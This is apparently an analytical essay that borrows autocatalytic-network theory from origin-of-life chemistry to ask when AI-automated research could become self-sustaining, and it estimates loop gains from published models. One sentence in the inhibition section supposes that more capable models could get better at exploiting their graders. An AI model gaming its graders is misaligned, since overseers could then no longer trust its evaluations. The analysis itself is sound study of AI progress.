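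Intermediate patterns mix these features. In what Hordijk and Steel call the sparse model, most molecules catalyse nothing, and the few catalysts each catalyse about one reaction in n. The probability of a RAF set rises gradually, and by the time one is likely, there is usually one whose size grows only with n². In the power-law model, the number of reactions each molecule catalyses has a long tail, so a few "hubs" catalyse very many. Its transition is nearly as steep as the uniform model's, although simulations suggest that its smallest RAF sets are smaller. Simulations up to n = 20 also found that the power-law model, like the others, needs more catalysis as n grows, although earlier, smaller runs had suggested otherwise.

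Kim and Sönmez give each molecule a random activity level, drawn from a distribution with a tail so heavy that the average activity is infinite. A few molecules then account for most of the total activity, and a RAF set can become almost certain even as a multiplier on every molecule's activity shrinks to zero. With lighter tails, the same shrinkage would rule out a RAF set.

### What a probability says about one network

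A curve such as 1 − e^−λ gives the fraction of a large collection of random networks that have closed at each level of catalysis. It does not describe one network that is 39 per cent closed and later 63 per cent closed. If we add catalysts to a single network one at a time, a RAF set first appears at one specific addition, whichever pattern the catalysts follow.

If the curve is steep, most networks close at nearly the same average level, so f is a good guide to whether a particular network has closed. It is a poor guide if the curve is shallow. For example, at λ = 1, 37 per cent of all-or-nothing networks still have no RAF set, while the rest have closed completely.

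AI research offers only one history, or a few closely related ones if each leading company counts separately, and that is too few to estimate a probability curve. Even a known probability of closure across random networks, whether high or low, would not prove whether a given laboratory will reach closure. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about the origin of life, citing the philosopher Roger White's argument that the probability of a proposed mechanism may be a poor measure of whether it is the right one.

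### The objection that catalysis is not random

The main objection to these results is that real molecules do not acquire their catalytic abilities at random. The chemical physicist Shneior Lifson criticised Kauffman's assumptions in 1997, and Hordijk and colleagues set out the biological version of the objection. Similar molecules tend to have similar properties, but random assignment ignores structure, so it can require a molecule of a few atoms to act on two particular long strings and not on others with identical ends.

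They responded by building structure into the model. In one version, a catalyst must contain a stretch of digits that matches the site where the strings join. In another, only strings of the maximum length can be catalysts. A third imposes both rules. The required level of catalysis still grows in proportion to n. The uniform model, adjusted for the smaller number of eligible catalysts, predicted the required probability to within about 1 per cent for the matching rule at n = 13, but was off by about 20 per cent for the length rule and 10 per cent for the combination.

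Smith and colleagues extended the linear result beyond strings. They let some reactions have more catalysts than others, and the required level of catalysis depends on the ratio of reactions to molecule types. They also simulated two separate families of polymers. The transition at n = 15 was sharp when each family catalysed only its own reactions, but when the families also catalysed each other's, the probability of closure rose more gradually, between about f = 1.3 and f = 2.0.

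These replies are limited because the theorem of Smith and colleagues assumes that the expected number of catalysts for any reaction is at most a fixed multiple of the expected number for any other. A reaction that nothing can catalyse violates that condition. Kim and Sönmez prove that without such restrictions, the average level of catalysis does not predict whether a network contains a RAF set. Some networks almost certainly contain one although every molecule's expected catalysis is far below the usual requirement, and others contain none although it is far above. The second case occurs, for example, when no reaction that starts from food has a catalyst, because catalysis elsewhere cannot make up for that.

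The objection therefore holds against applying a number such as 1.29 to another system, but not against the RAF test itself, which takes the actual catalysts as given, as in the studies of *E. coli*.

### Many narrow tools or one general model

An AI laboratory that automated its research with hundreds of narrow tools, each good at one or two steps, would resemble the uniform model. It might automate many steps without closing any loop before a large part of the work closed at once. The remaining steps might then follow over a long period.

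AI research today looks more like the generalist pattern, because companies already use language models at many steps. One new model can therefore add catalysts to several steps at once.

The closest formal parallel may be the Wills–Henderson model, which Hordijk and colleagues also analyse. Strings grow one digit at a time, and the reactions fall into four categories according to the last digit and the one added. Only strings of the maximum length can be catalysts, and a string that catalyses one reaction in a category catalyses all of them, much as a model that can write one experiment's code can usually write another's. If each category has λ catalysts on average, the chance that all four have at least one is about (1 − e^−λ)⁴, which is 16 per cent for λ = 1 and 56 per cent for λ = 2. In simulations with n = 8, 97 per cent of the maxRAFs used all four categories, so closure nearly always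 happened only when the last category gained a catalyst, and it then included the whole network.

The formula treats the categories as independent, but AI models from different companies learn from similar data by similar methods, so they are likely to share weaknesses. If none of them can judge open-ended research, adding ten more of the same kind leaves that category without a catalyst, and the loop stays open, as it did in the five-step example when only the human could judge. A single training advance that fixed this weakness could close the loop at several companies within a short time.

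Laboratories also choose what to automate. They can see which step is holding up their research and direct effort at it, whereas in chemistry before life, nothing directed catalysts to the reactions that lacked them. Closure could therefore come at a much lower average level of automation than a random model suggests, provided that effort can automate the missing step.

Some of the abruptness comes from the test, which counts a model as either able or unable to do a step, even though reliability improves gradually. If a model's judgement of research results improved from acceptable in 70 per cent of cases to 95 per cent, closure would appear at whatever cut-off the assessor had chosen, though the laboratory's daily work might change smoothly throughout.

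### When products block reactions

Some molecules also inhibit reactions, and in the usual formal treatment one inhibitor stops a reaction, however many catalysts the reaction has. Kauffman and Steel give an economic example, in which producing internal combustion engines led manufacturers to abandon the processes for building steam engines.

When molecules can also inhibit reactions, a self-sustaining set must not make anything that blocks its own reactions. Two sets can each meet this condition but fail it when combined, because one makes an inhibitor of the other's reactions. So these sets, unlike ordinary RAF sets, may not combine into a single largest one.

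Closure can occur despite severe inhibition. Hordijk and Steel tested ten uniform networks with n = 10 in which the average molecule catalysed four reactions and inhibited six. All ten still contained an uninhibited RAF set, with around 2,600 reactions, compared with about 6,400 if inhibition is ignored. In another test, they took ten networks that had RAF sets at a much lower level of catalysis and made 10 of the 2,046 molecules in each inhibitors, each blocking about 130 reactions. Eight networks kept an uninhibited set with at least 88 per cent of the original reactions, while the other two had no uninhibited RAF set left.

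For uniform networks, Kauffman and Steel prove that doubling the level of catalysis makes up for a limited amount of inhibition, as measured by the expected number of RAF sets. Hordijk and Steel point out that if inhibition rises along with catalysis, uninhibited sets can exist only at intermediate levels. At lower levels there are too few catalysts, and at higher levels the inhibitors eventually block every possible set.

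AI research could face a similar window if more capable models were also better at exploiting their graders. A company might also respond to a new model by dropping an older tool or disbanding a team that another step still needed. But the formal rule that one inhibitor blocks a reaction, however many catalysts it has, is too strict for a laboratory. A laboratory can filter corrupted data, repair a grader or restore the old tool, so this kind of inhibition would more often slow the loop than break it.

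## Why a closed network may still fail to grow

A network passes the RAF test if it can make everything it needs, however slowly. But molecules also break down, get used up in side reactions or wash away, so a network that passes can still die out if it loses them faster than it replaces them.

### Two molecules that make each other

Take Kauffman's pair, in which A and B each catalyse the formation of the other from food. Suppose that food is plentiful, each B produces A at rate k₁, each A produces B at rate k₂, and both disappear at rate d. The amounts a and b then change as follows:

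da/dt = k₁b − d·a

db/dt = k₂a − d·b

The pair settles into a fixed ratio of A to B, after which both amounts grow or shrink at a common rate g. The equations then become (g + d)a = k₁b and (g + d)b = k₂a. Multiplying them gives (g + d)² = k₁k₂, so the long-run growth rate is

g = √(k₁k₂) − d

If k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 0.25, the square root of k₁k₂ is 1. At d = 0.8 the pair grows at a rate of 0.2 and doubles about every 3.5 units of time. At d = 1.2 it shrinks at the same rate and halves in the same time. The network is the same RAF set in both cases.

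The square root is the geometric mean of the two rates, so a fast reaction only partly makes up for a slow one. The ordinary average of 4 and 0.25 is about 2.1, which would wrongly suggest that the pair survives at d = 1.2. Quadrupling either rate doubles the geometric mean, so speeding up the fast reaction helps as much as speeding up the slow one by the same factor. This holds only while food is plentiful. If the fast reaction were already using all the food it could get, a better catalyst for it would have no effect.

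We can reach the same result by following one molecule around the loop. A molecule of A lasts for 1/d on average, so it produces k₂/d molecules of B, each of which produces k₁/d molecules of A. One molecule of A thus leads to k₁k₂/d² new ones, which is 1.56 at d = 0.8 and 0.69 at d = 1.2. The pair grows if this number is above one. The loop gain of AI research is the same kind of number.

### Growth in larger networks

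For a network with many types of molecule, the rates form a square table, or matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which type j produces type i. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the growth rate, before losses, of a mixture whose proportions stay constant. If every type disappears at the same rate d, the network's long-run growth rate is that eigenvalue minus d. For the pair, the largest eigenvalue is √(k₁k₂).

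*Formation and Destruction of Autocatalytic Sets in an Evolving Network Model* states the Perron–Frobenius theorem in full. The theorem guarantees that a matrix without negative entries has such an eigenvalue and that it is real and not negative. Weakening a catalyst never raises the eigenvalue. If every type can reach every other through a chain of catalysis, weakening any catalyst lowers it, so even minor reactions contribute to growth.

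The largest eigenvalue of a big network can usually be calculated only numerically. *Stability conditions of chemical networks in a linear framework* (Despons, Unterberger and Lacoste, 2025) gives a simpler test that also allows each type its own rate of loss. The test generalises the count of successors by adding up the weights of all routes from a molecule back to its own type. If every type can reach every other, the network grows exactly when this total exceeds one. The total falls as losses rise, so each network has a decay threshold, a level of loss above which it can no longer grow. If the total is only slightly above one, a small change in rates could make the network decline.

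This test assumes that production is proportional to the amount of catalyst, which is realistic when catalysts are scarce and food is abundant. The test can therefore show whether a small amount of catalyst will grow, but not how large that amount will become.

### Long loops and lucky starts

The length of a loop matters because a molecule can be lost at every step. Suppose a molecule must pass through N steps, each with a probability s of success, before it splits into two copies of itself. The loop grows only if 2sᴺ is above one, a rule that Despons and colleagues trace to the chemist G. King. At 95 per cent success per step, a loop can have at most 13 steps and still grow. At 90 per cent, the limit is six.

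Loops can tolerate more failure if they have shortcuts. In *Universal motifs and the diversity of autocatalytic systems*, Blokhuis, Lacoste and Nghe (2020) compared five networks, each with six molecules and six reactions, and gave every step the same chance of success. The simple cycle needs six steps to produce an extra molecule and survives only if each step succeeds at least 89 per cent of the time. The most interconnected network needs only two steps and survives down to about 71 per cent, so it tolerates almost three times the failure rate.

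Blokhuis and colleagues prove that minimal self-amplifying networks come in only five basic types, and that every such network contains at least one of what they call a fork, a reaction in which one member of the network turns into two. They found three of the types in known chemistry, but no examples of the other two.

A network above the decay threshold can still die out by chance while it is small. If a molecule has probability p of completing the cycle and doubling, and is otherwise lost, Blokhuis and colleagues calculate that its line eventually dies out with probability 1/p − 1 when p is at least one half. At p = 0.6, the number of molecules grows on average, but two in three lines still die out. At p = 0.8, one in four does.

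Two loops that would each die out alone can also grow together. In one arrangement that Despons and colleagues analyse, the combined network grows if the two loops' separate totals add up to more than one, so totals of 0.6 and 0.5 are enough. This is possible because a molecule that leaves one loop for the other counts as lost when each loop is assessed alone, but not when the loops are joined. By analogy, a research team whose tools save it less work than they take to build could still help a company's whole research loop to grow if other teams used the tools.

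### Self-maintenance without growth

Chemical organisation theory takes account of quantities as well as connections. It uses a stoichiometric matrix S, which lists how many molecules of each type every reaction makes or uses up. The list v gives the rate of each reaction. A network maintains itself if some choice of v, with every rate above zero, satisfies

Sv ≥ 0

In an organisation, no molecule disappears faster than reactions replace it. According to *Phenotype prediction in regulated metabolic networks*, an organisation must also be closed, which here means that its members cannot react to make anything outside the set.

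A and B together satisfy the condition at every value of d. If one molecule of each forms and one of each breaks down per unit of time, Sv is zero. The condition requires only that suitable rates exist, not that the network's chemistry produces them. At d = 1.2, no mixture of A and B replaces both as fast as they disappear, so the pair dies out even though it is self-maintaining by this definition.

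Under the theory, some networks that fail the RAF test can also sustain themselves. One example is a ring of three reactions that each need the product of the one before. Steel and colleagues show that if all three run at the same speed, each product forms as fast as the next reaction uses it, so the ring can keep going once it exists. By analogy, a research loop that trains each model from the weights of the last one can also keep going once it exists.

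In practice, the RAF test is easier to apply than a test for organisations. Steel and colleagues note that finding out whether a network contains any non-empty organisation is NP-complete, whereas the RAF algorithm runs in polynomial time.

### Sudden rises and crashes

In *Autocatalytic Sets and the Growth of Complexity in an Evolutionary Model* (1998), the physicists Sanjay Jain and Sandeep Krishna model a network whose connections change as its populations grow. The network has a fixed number of species. Each species has a small chance p of catalysing any other, and none catalyses itself. Once the populations settle into stable proportions, the model removes one of the least abundant species, replaces it with a new one that has random connections, and repeats the process.

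In a typical run with 100 species and about 25 links, no autocatalytic set formed in the first 1,642 rounds. At round 1,643 a chance replacement completed one, and the network's largest eigenvalue jumped from zero to one. By round 2,589 the set had spread to all 100 species. The largest eigenvalue is zero in a network without loops. Every link has strength one, so two species that catalyse each other raise it to √(1 × 1) = 1.

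The autocatalytic set spreads because its members multiply faster than everything else. Species outside it fall to a negligible share, so the model removes only them. Any newcomer that a member catalyses joins the set. Selection is essential to this spread, because when Jain and Krishna removed species at random instead, autocatalytic sets formed and disappeared again.

In *A model for the emergence of cooperation, interdependence and structure*, Jain and Krishna (2001) made half of the initial links harmful, so that one species depleted another, and gave the links varying strengths. An autocatalytic set still appeared and spread in each of several hundred runs. In the run they describe most fully, the set formed at round 1,904 and included all 100 species by round 3,643, when the network had 117 helpful links. If that many links were placed at random, the chance that every species would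 belong to such a set is about one in 10¹⁶.

Both models track each species' share of the total population, so these runs do not show that closure makes a population grow. In the 1998 model, a loss rate shared by all species cancels out of the equations for the shares. If that rate were 1.2, the first autocatalytic set would still take over the network, but its population would be shrinking. The models also assume unlimited ingredients, so their autocatalytic sets need only meet the catalytic half of the RAF definition.

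Once the set includes every species, the model has to remove one of its members each round. Usually this does little damage, but some members are keystone species, whose removal replaces the network's core entirely. The core is the group of species that sustains all the others. In Jain and Krishna's *Large extinctions in an evolutionary model*, 1.55 million rounds produced 701 crashes, in each of which more than half of the species lost their populations in a single round. In 612 of these, the new core had no link in common with the old one:

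| Cause of the change of core | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The loss of a keystone species destroyed the autocatalytic set completely | 136 |
| The loss of a keystone species let an existing rival loop take over | 235 |
| A new species formed a loop that took over | 241 |

In one complete collapse, the number of populated species fell from 100 to 2. The removed species had been among the least abundant, but it belonged to the only loop that supported the rest. A component's level of use is therefore a poor guide to how much of the network depends on it.

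In some takeovers, an old loop feeds a new one of equal strength. The new loop grows by itself and also receives a supply from the old one, so its share approaches 100 per cent, although the old loop keeps growing as fast as before. Jain and Krishna compare such takeovers to the car replacing the horse-drawn carriage. Losing a keystone does more harm because it lowers the growth rate. In one example, the largest eigenvalue fell from 1.24 to 1 when a rival loop took over, and the number of populated species fell from 100 to 3.

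### What real chemical networks show

The best laboratory example is an RNA system that Nilesh Vaidya, Niles Lehman and colleagues reported in 2012. Its ribozymes assemble from shorter RNA fragments and differ in two letters. The first letter determines which assemblies a ribozyme can catalyse, and the second determines which ribozymes can catalyse its own assembly. Each can be any of the four RNA letters, so there are 16 ribozymes. A ribozyme catalyses an assembly if its first letter pairs with the second letter of the ribozyme being assembled, so each one catalyses four of the 16 reactions. At regular intervals the experimenters moved a tenth of the mixture into a fresh supply of fragments, which would have diluted away any ribozymes that did not multiply.

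Hordijk and Steel (2012) applied the RAF test in *A formal model of autocatalytic sets emerging in an RNA replicator system* and found that all 16 reactions form a RAF set. They also corrected the original report, which had concluded that no closed network was possible after one hour. The report's diagram had left out several catalytic links. With these restored, seven of the reactions already formed a RAF set at one hour, and the set grew to 11 by eight hours.

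Hordijk and Steel calculate that if the same 64 catalytic links were distributed at random, all 16 reactions would still form a RAF set about 74 per cent of the time, so the closure of the full system is not surprising. Their simulations are more informative because they include reaction rates. The RAF sets grew in a different order in each run, so Hordijk and Steel predict that repeating the experiment would give a different sequence of sets.

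In another simulation, three molecules that catalysed one another in a ring competed for the same food with three that each catalysed only themselves. The ring usually won because it needed only one uncatalysed reaction to get started, while the self-catalysing group needed three. Occasionally the self-catalysing group started early and won. The simulation also predicts that the ring would recover faster than the self-catalysing group after losing a member, which a laboratory could test.

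Evidence from living cells is on a larger scale but is less informative about growth. Several modelling choices made it easier for Sousa and colleagues to find a RAF set in nearly all of *E. coli*'s metabolism. Besides the generic protein catalyst, their food set included one catalyst for reactions with an unknown enzyme and another for reactions that run without a catalyst. Of the 1,787 reactions in the maxRAF, 219 are artificial bookkeeping steps that combine several helper molecules into one catalyst. The result shows that the RAF definition fits a cell biologists already knew could sustain itself, but it doesn't predict how fast the cell grows or whether it would grow in a different medium.

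In an example from Hordijk and Steel, *E. coli* in a dish with nutrients soon fills the dish. If someone grinds the same bacteria into their constituent molecules and puts those in a sterile dish with the same nutrients, nothing happens. The same reactions are possible, but the molecules are no longer held together in the arrangement that lets the reactions sustain one another.

Joana Xavier and colleagues looked for traces of much older networks in the metabolism of microbes that live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide without oxygen. In *Autocatalytic chemical networks at the origin of metabolism*, they report that small-molecule catalysts are enough for RAF sets that make amino acids and the bases of RNA. When they started with amino acids and bases but no organic catalysts, they found no metabolic RAF sets. This comparison is more informative than the *E. coli* result because it could have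 come out either way. They take it as evidence that autocatalytic networks came before proteins and RNA, although modern metabolism is only indirect evidence of what happened about four billion years ago.

*Small-molecule autocatalytic networks are universal metabolic fossils* (2022) found autocatalytic sets of 3 to 619 reactions in all 6,683 prokaryotic cases it examined. Since every organism had such a set, having one cannot explain why some microbes grow faster than others.

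### Growth without evolution

A network can also grow without changing. In 2010 Vera Vasas, Eörs Szathmáry and Mauro Santos argued that autocatalytic networks without genes evolve poorly. They simulated assemblies of molecules that pass on information only through how many molecules of each type they contain. The assemblies copied this composition so inaccurately that natural selection could not preserve the better ones, and the populations drifted back to a state determined by the underlying chemistry.

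Hordijk and colleagues replied that many RAF sets contain smaller ones, which can serve as heritable units. Their example has five reactions that split into two independent RAF sets. Droplets could contain either set or both, and would pass on what they had when they divided. A droplet could gain a set through a rare uncatalysed reaction, or lose one if none of that set's molecules reached a daughter droplet. The droplets would then have inheritance and variation, and could compete for food. In support, Hordijk and colleagues cite simulations that Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos had themselves published in 2012 with Kauffman and Chrisantha Fernando.

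The number of smaller RAF sets overstates how much variety selection can act on. If a set leaves out a reaction whose ingredients and catalyst are already present, that reaction will soon start and enlarge the set. Only sets that leave out no such reaction can last as distinct alternatives, and Hordijk and Steel call these closed RAF sets. The 16-ribozyme system probably contains more than 32,000 smaller RAF sets, but its only closed one is the full system. Left alone with enough food, each smaller set would grow into the full system. A subsystem of seven ribozymes has two closed sets.

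The reply therefore shows that some autocatalytic networks can evolve, but not that most can. Direct evidence has accumulated slowly. In 2021, Ameta, Arsène and colleagues wrote in *Darwinian properties and their trade-offs in autocatalytic RNA reaction networks* that a general understanding of how a network's layout affects its ability to evolve was still lacking.

A company can copy a model's weights exactly, so inaccurate copying is not a problem for AI research, but limited variety could be. If each model generated and judged the training data for the next, the models might keep producing the same ideas, however many copies the company ran.

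### From chemistry to technology

Lorenzo Napolitano and colleagues (2018) looked for autocatalytic sets in patent records. They built a network of technology fields, linking one field to another if patents in the first preceded patents in the second, in the same region, more often than chance would predict. The network contained an autocatalytic set that grew over time. Fields in its core appeared in more patents than other fields, and the core's members changed from period to period, much as in Jain and Krishna's model.

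Finding the set mainly redescribes the data, because the links record the order of events, not whether one field helped another. A new research programme that encouraged several related fields, some sooner than others, could produce the same pattern. The higher patenting in the core is closer to a test, since Jain and Krishna's model implies that core members should do well. A stronger test would be to identify the core from patents up to a given year and then check whether its fields grew faster afterwards.

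Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman have also studied an equation for the growth of variety, which comes from Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible (TAP). The theory holds that each new thing makes further new things possible by combination. If M is the number of different items at time t, the equation is

M(t+1) = M(t) + Σ αᵢ · C(M(t), i)

Here C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of M, and αᵢ is the chance that a given group of i items yields something new in one step. The sum runs from i = 1 to M.

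Suppose αᵢ = 0.01ⁱ, so that larger combinations are much less likely to succeed. The sum then simplifies to 1.01ᴹ − 1. If time is continuous, going from 10 items to 100 takes about 190 steps, and the number of items becomes infinite within another 46. The graph has a long flat stretch before a steep rise.

Losses create a threshold here too, but it depends on how many items exist. If 2 per cent of items fall out of use at each step, a collection of 100 shrinks on average, because it loses two items per step and gains only 1.7. A collection of 150 loses three and gains about 3.4, so it grows without limit. The break-even point is about 127 items. Of two economies with the same rules, one could therefore grow while the other shrinks, because it started with more tools.

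The equation's fit to history is weak evidence for the theory, because many other equations produce a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. *Autocatalytic Sets Arising in a Combinatorial Model of Chemical Evolution* (Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman, 2022) combines this kind of innovation with random catalysis and works out when autocatalytic sets arise. The paper checks its results against computer simulations, which tests the mathematics but not whether real technologies behave this way.

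The equation also leaves out the time and computing power needed to test combinations. A collection of 100 items contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the equation assumes that each one could produce something new at every step. In a laboratory, a person or a model has to choose which combinations to test. If time and computing power are scarce, the number of untried combinations can grow enormously while the rate of discovery barely changes.

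## The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in AI research

In the TAP equation, every new item makes more discoveries possible. Most economic models of research assume instead that discoveries get harder to make, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. The economist Charles Jones built this assumption into a growth model in 1995, and economists who study AI research usually start from that model.

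### Ideas that get harder to find

Cunningham and colleagues apply the Jones model to algorithmic efficiency, written A. A doubles when better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability. By one measure, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

The speed of improvement, Ȧ, depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on the efficiency already reached:

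Ȧ = L^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ is at most one, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = L^λ · A^(−β)

If β is positive and the staff is fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. For example, if λ and β are both one, a staff that took one year to double A would take two years for the next doubling and four for the one after. To double A every year, the laboratory would have to double its staff every year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

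The exponent 1 − β is the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A. With a fixed staff, growth could speed up only if this elasticity were above one, so that each discovery made the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates well below one for industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software also find it below one when no other feedback loop is present.

### A loop through better AI

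AI adds another route from A back to Ȧ. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and a more capable model helps to find better algorithms. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in A raises AI capability, C, by q per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in C raises Ȧ by p per cent. The whole loop then raises Ȧ by p × q per cent. The direct effect of A on Ȧ still applies, so progress accelerates without more staff or compute when

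(1 − β) + pq > 1

This is the simplest case of a general rule that Cunningham and colleagues derive, which is to multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the products. Suppose, for illustration, that β = 0.8, q = 0.5 and p = 1.2. The total is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and each 1 per cent gain in efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 0.2 per cent. If p rose to 1.8, the total would be 1.1, and each 1 per cent gain would raise the growth rate by about 0.1 per cent. When the total is exactly one, growth is exponential.

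The condition is equivalent to pq/β > 1. The left-hand side is the loop gain, the strength of the returning improvement divided by the growing difficulty of the next one. It is 0.75 in the first example and about 1.13 in the second.

This threshold differs from the one for Kauffman's pair of molecules. When food is plentiful, doubling the amount of A and B always doubles the rate at which new molecules form, so the elasticity is exactly one, and the pair either grows or dies out at a constant rate. Algorithms do not decay in this model, so below the threshold research keeps improving them, but more and more slowly.

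The capability in the loop can also be narrow, because only AI's skill at finding better algorithms matters. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which this skill improves quickly while skills useful to the rest of the economy lag for lack of data. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate without a matching acceleration in economic growth. They think this is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, since computers can check an optimised program far more easily than most other work.

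### Putting numbers on the loop

To estimate the loop gain, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI workers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort. They assume that effort from AI works on the existing stock of algorithms just as effort from people does. The loop gain then has three parts:

loop gain = return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

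The return to research is λ/β, which one can estimate without knowing λ or β separately. If algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate, growing effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The return therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They base the figure for effort on staff at leading companies, which grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold.

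Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. Among existing models, those with about 2.7 times the training compute score roughly 6.5 points higher, so a doubling corresponds to about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

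With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself if each doubling of efficiency at least doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, so a gain of 4.5 points must double effort, or raise it by about 15 per cent per point (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

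Cunningham and colleagues base the actual figure on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by only 48 per cent, and the loop gain would be about 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points for the loop gain to reach one.

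### How far to trust the estimate

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It is the engineers' own estimate, and a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would put the loop gain at about 0.28. The survey was also about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the calculation combines one model's effect with another model's score.

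A more serious problem is that making engineers faster does not speed up all of research by the same factor, because experiments still need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same share in research effort, quadrupling its productivity multiplies effort by the cube root of four, or 1.6. The gain is then 3 per cent a point, and the loop gain is 0.19.

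But the average over the period could hide a recent rise in the gain per point. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI made research 1.5 times as productive over the first 12 points and that the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last four. The latest gains would then be about 25 per cent a point, well above the threshold. Some rise is likely. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models could do almost no research work.

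The return to research matters just as much. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call it r and define it as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. They report Epoch AI's estimates for several fields, including 0.8 for computer chess and 1.4 for computer vision. Tadepalli lists an estimate of 1.89 for language models. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would imply a return of 2.1 if research effort still tripled each year. The table repeats their calculation with each value.

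| Basis for the return to research | Return | Rise in effort needed per index point | Loop gain if the uplift was fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% | 0.45 |
| Baseline of Cunningham and colleagues | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 14% | 0.60 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 11% | 0.79 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 8% | 1.06 |
| Efficiency growing tenfold a year | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

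In the last two rows, the loop is above the threshold even though the survey result is unchanged. All the estimates of returns are imprecise, with ranges of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision. The low value for chess programs is weaker evidence than the value for language models, because the kind of chess program studied does not use deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

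The most recent estimate, Tadepalli's from October 2026, divides efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by staff growth of about 2.4-fold. Much of the efficiency figure comes from the fall in the computing power that open models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. The result hardly changes the baseline, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate also does not remeasure how much a better model adds to research effort, so it cannot confirm or replace the 9 per cent figure.

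Cunningham and colleagues collected most of their data before 2025, and two of the assumptions have weakened since. The first is that effort grows steadily. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing faster than threefold a year and algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, the return is below 1. The second assumption is that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does. Some recent algorithmic gains appear mainly in very large training runs, so better algorithms may be worth less than 4.5 points per doubling to a laboratory that cannot enlarge its runs.

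In a research note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They consider the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. The estimate of 0.56 is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop was below the threshold on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but poor evidence of how far below it was by the end of that period.

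### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev reaches a similar threshold by asking what happens to one small improvement. His variable x measures research capability on a logarithmic scale, by how far the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen. It grows at the rate

dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ

Here r is the baseline rate of research, which rises with money and staff (it is not Eth and Davidson's r). The function f(x) falls as research gets harder, and the factor e^Φ is the boost from AI. Three quantities determine what happens to a small improvement:

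- Frontier hardening, σ, is the proportional rate at which f falls as x rises. If σ = 2, adding 0.01 to x makes further progress about 2 per cent slower.
- Recursive gain, a, is the proportional rise in research productivity per unit of x if nothing in the development process gets in the way.
- Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that reaches a successor model.

Suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ, while x is growing at speed v. The harder frontier slows progress by vσξ, and the better AI speeds it up by vχaξ. Leaving out the delay before the improvement returns, the lead changes at the rate

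dξ/dt = v(χa − σ)ξ

The lead grows if χa is larger than σ, so the threshold lies where

R = χa/σ = 1

Delay affects how quickly the lead grows or shrinks, but it does not move the threshold.

R and the loop gain are the same number if χa and σ are constant and there is no delay. Under those conditions, substituting A = e^x turns Burtsev's equation into Ȧ = r · A^(1−σ+χa), which is the equation of Cunningham and colleagues with σ in place of β and χa in place of pq. Burtsev's version splits the strength of the loop into what AI could contribute (a) and how much of that the development process lets through (χ). Even a highly autonomous system can have a low χ if most of its output fails evaluation.

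### Faster progress without a stronger loop

The speed v multiplies both the feedback and the hardening, so it cancels out of R. A laboratory with a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2 has an R of 0.75. If it doubles its baseline rate of research, x grows twice as fast, but its problems also get harder twice as fast, and R stays at 0.75. If it instead improves its testing so that χ rises to 0.8, R becomes 1.2, even if progress is no faster at first.

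Money can make the existing research process run faster, but it could also raise χ or a if a company spends it on evaluation or on computing power for experiments. Burtsev's result applies to spending that has only the first effect. Rapid progress during an investment boom is therefore weak evidence that AI research has passed the growth threshold.

R can also rise above one and fall back. In Burtsev's main example, research within the current approach has a limit at x = 1, and σ = 2/(1 − x), so hardening becomes extreme near the limit. Meanwhile χ climbs from 0.5 towards 1 as AI becomes more capable. With a = 3, the values are as follows:

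| Capability, x | Closure, χ | Hardening, σ | R |
|---|---|---|---|
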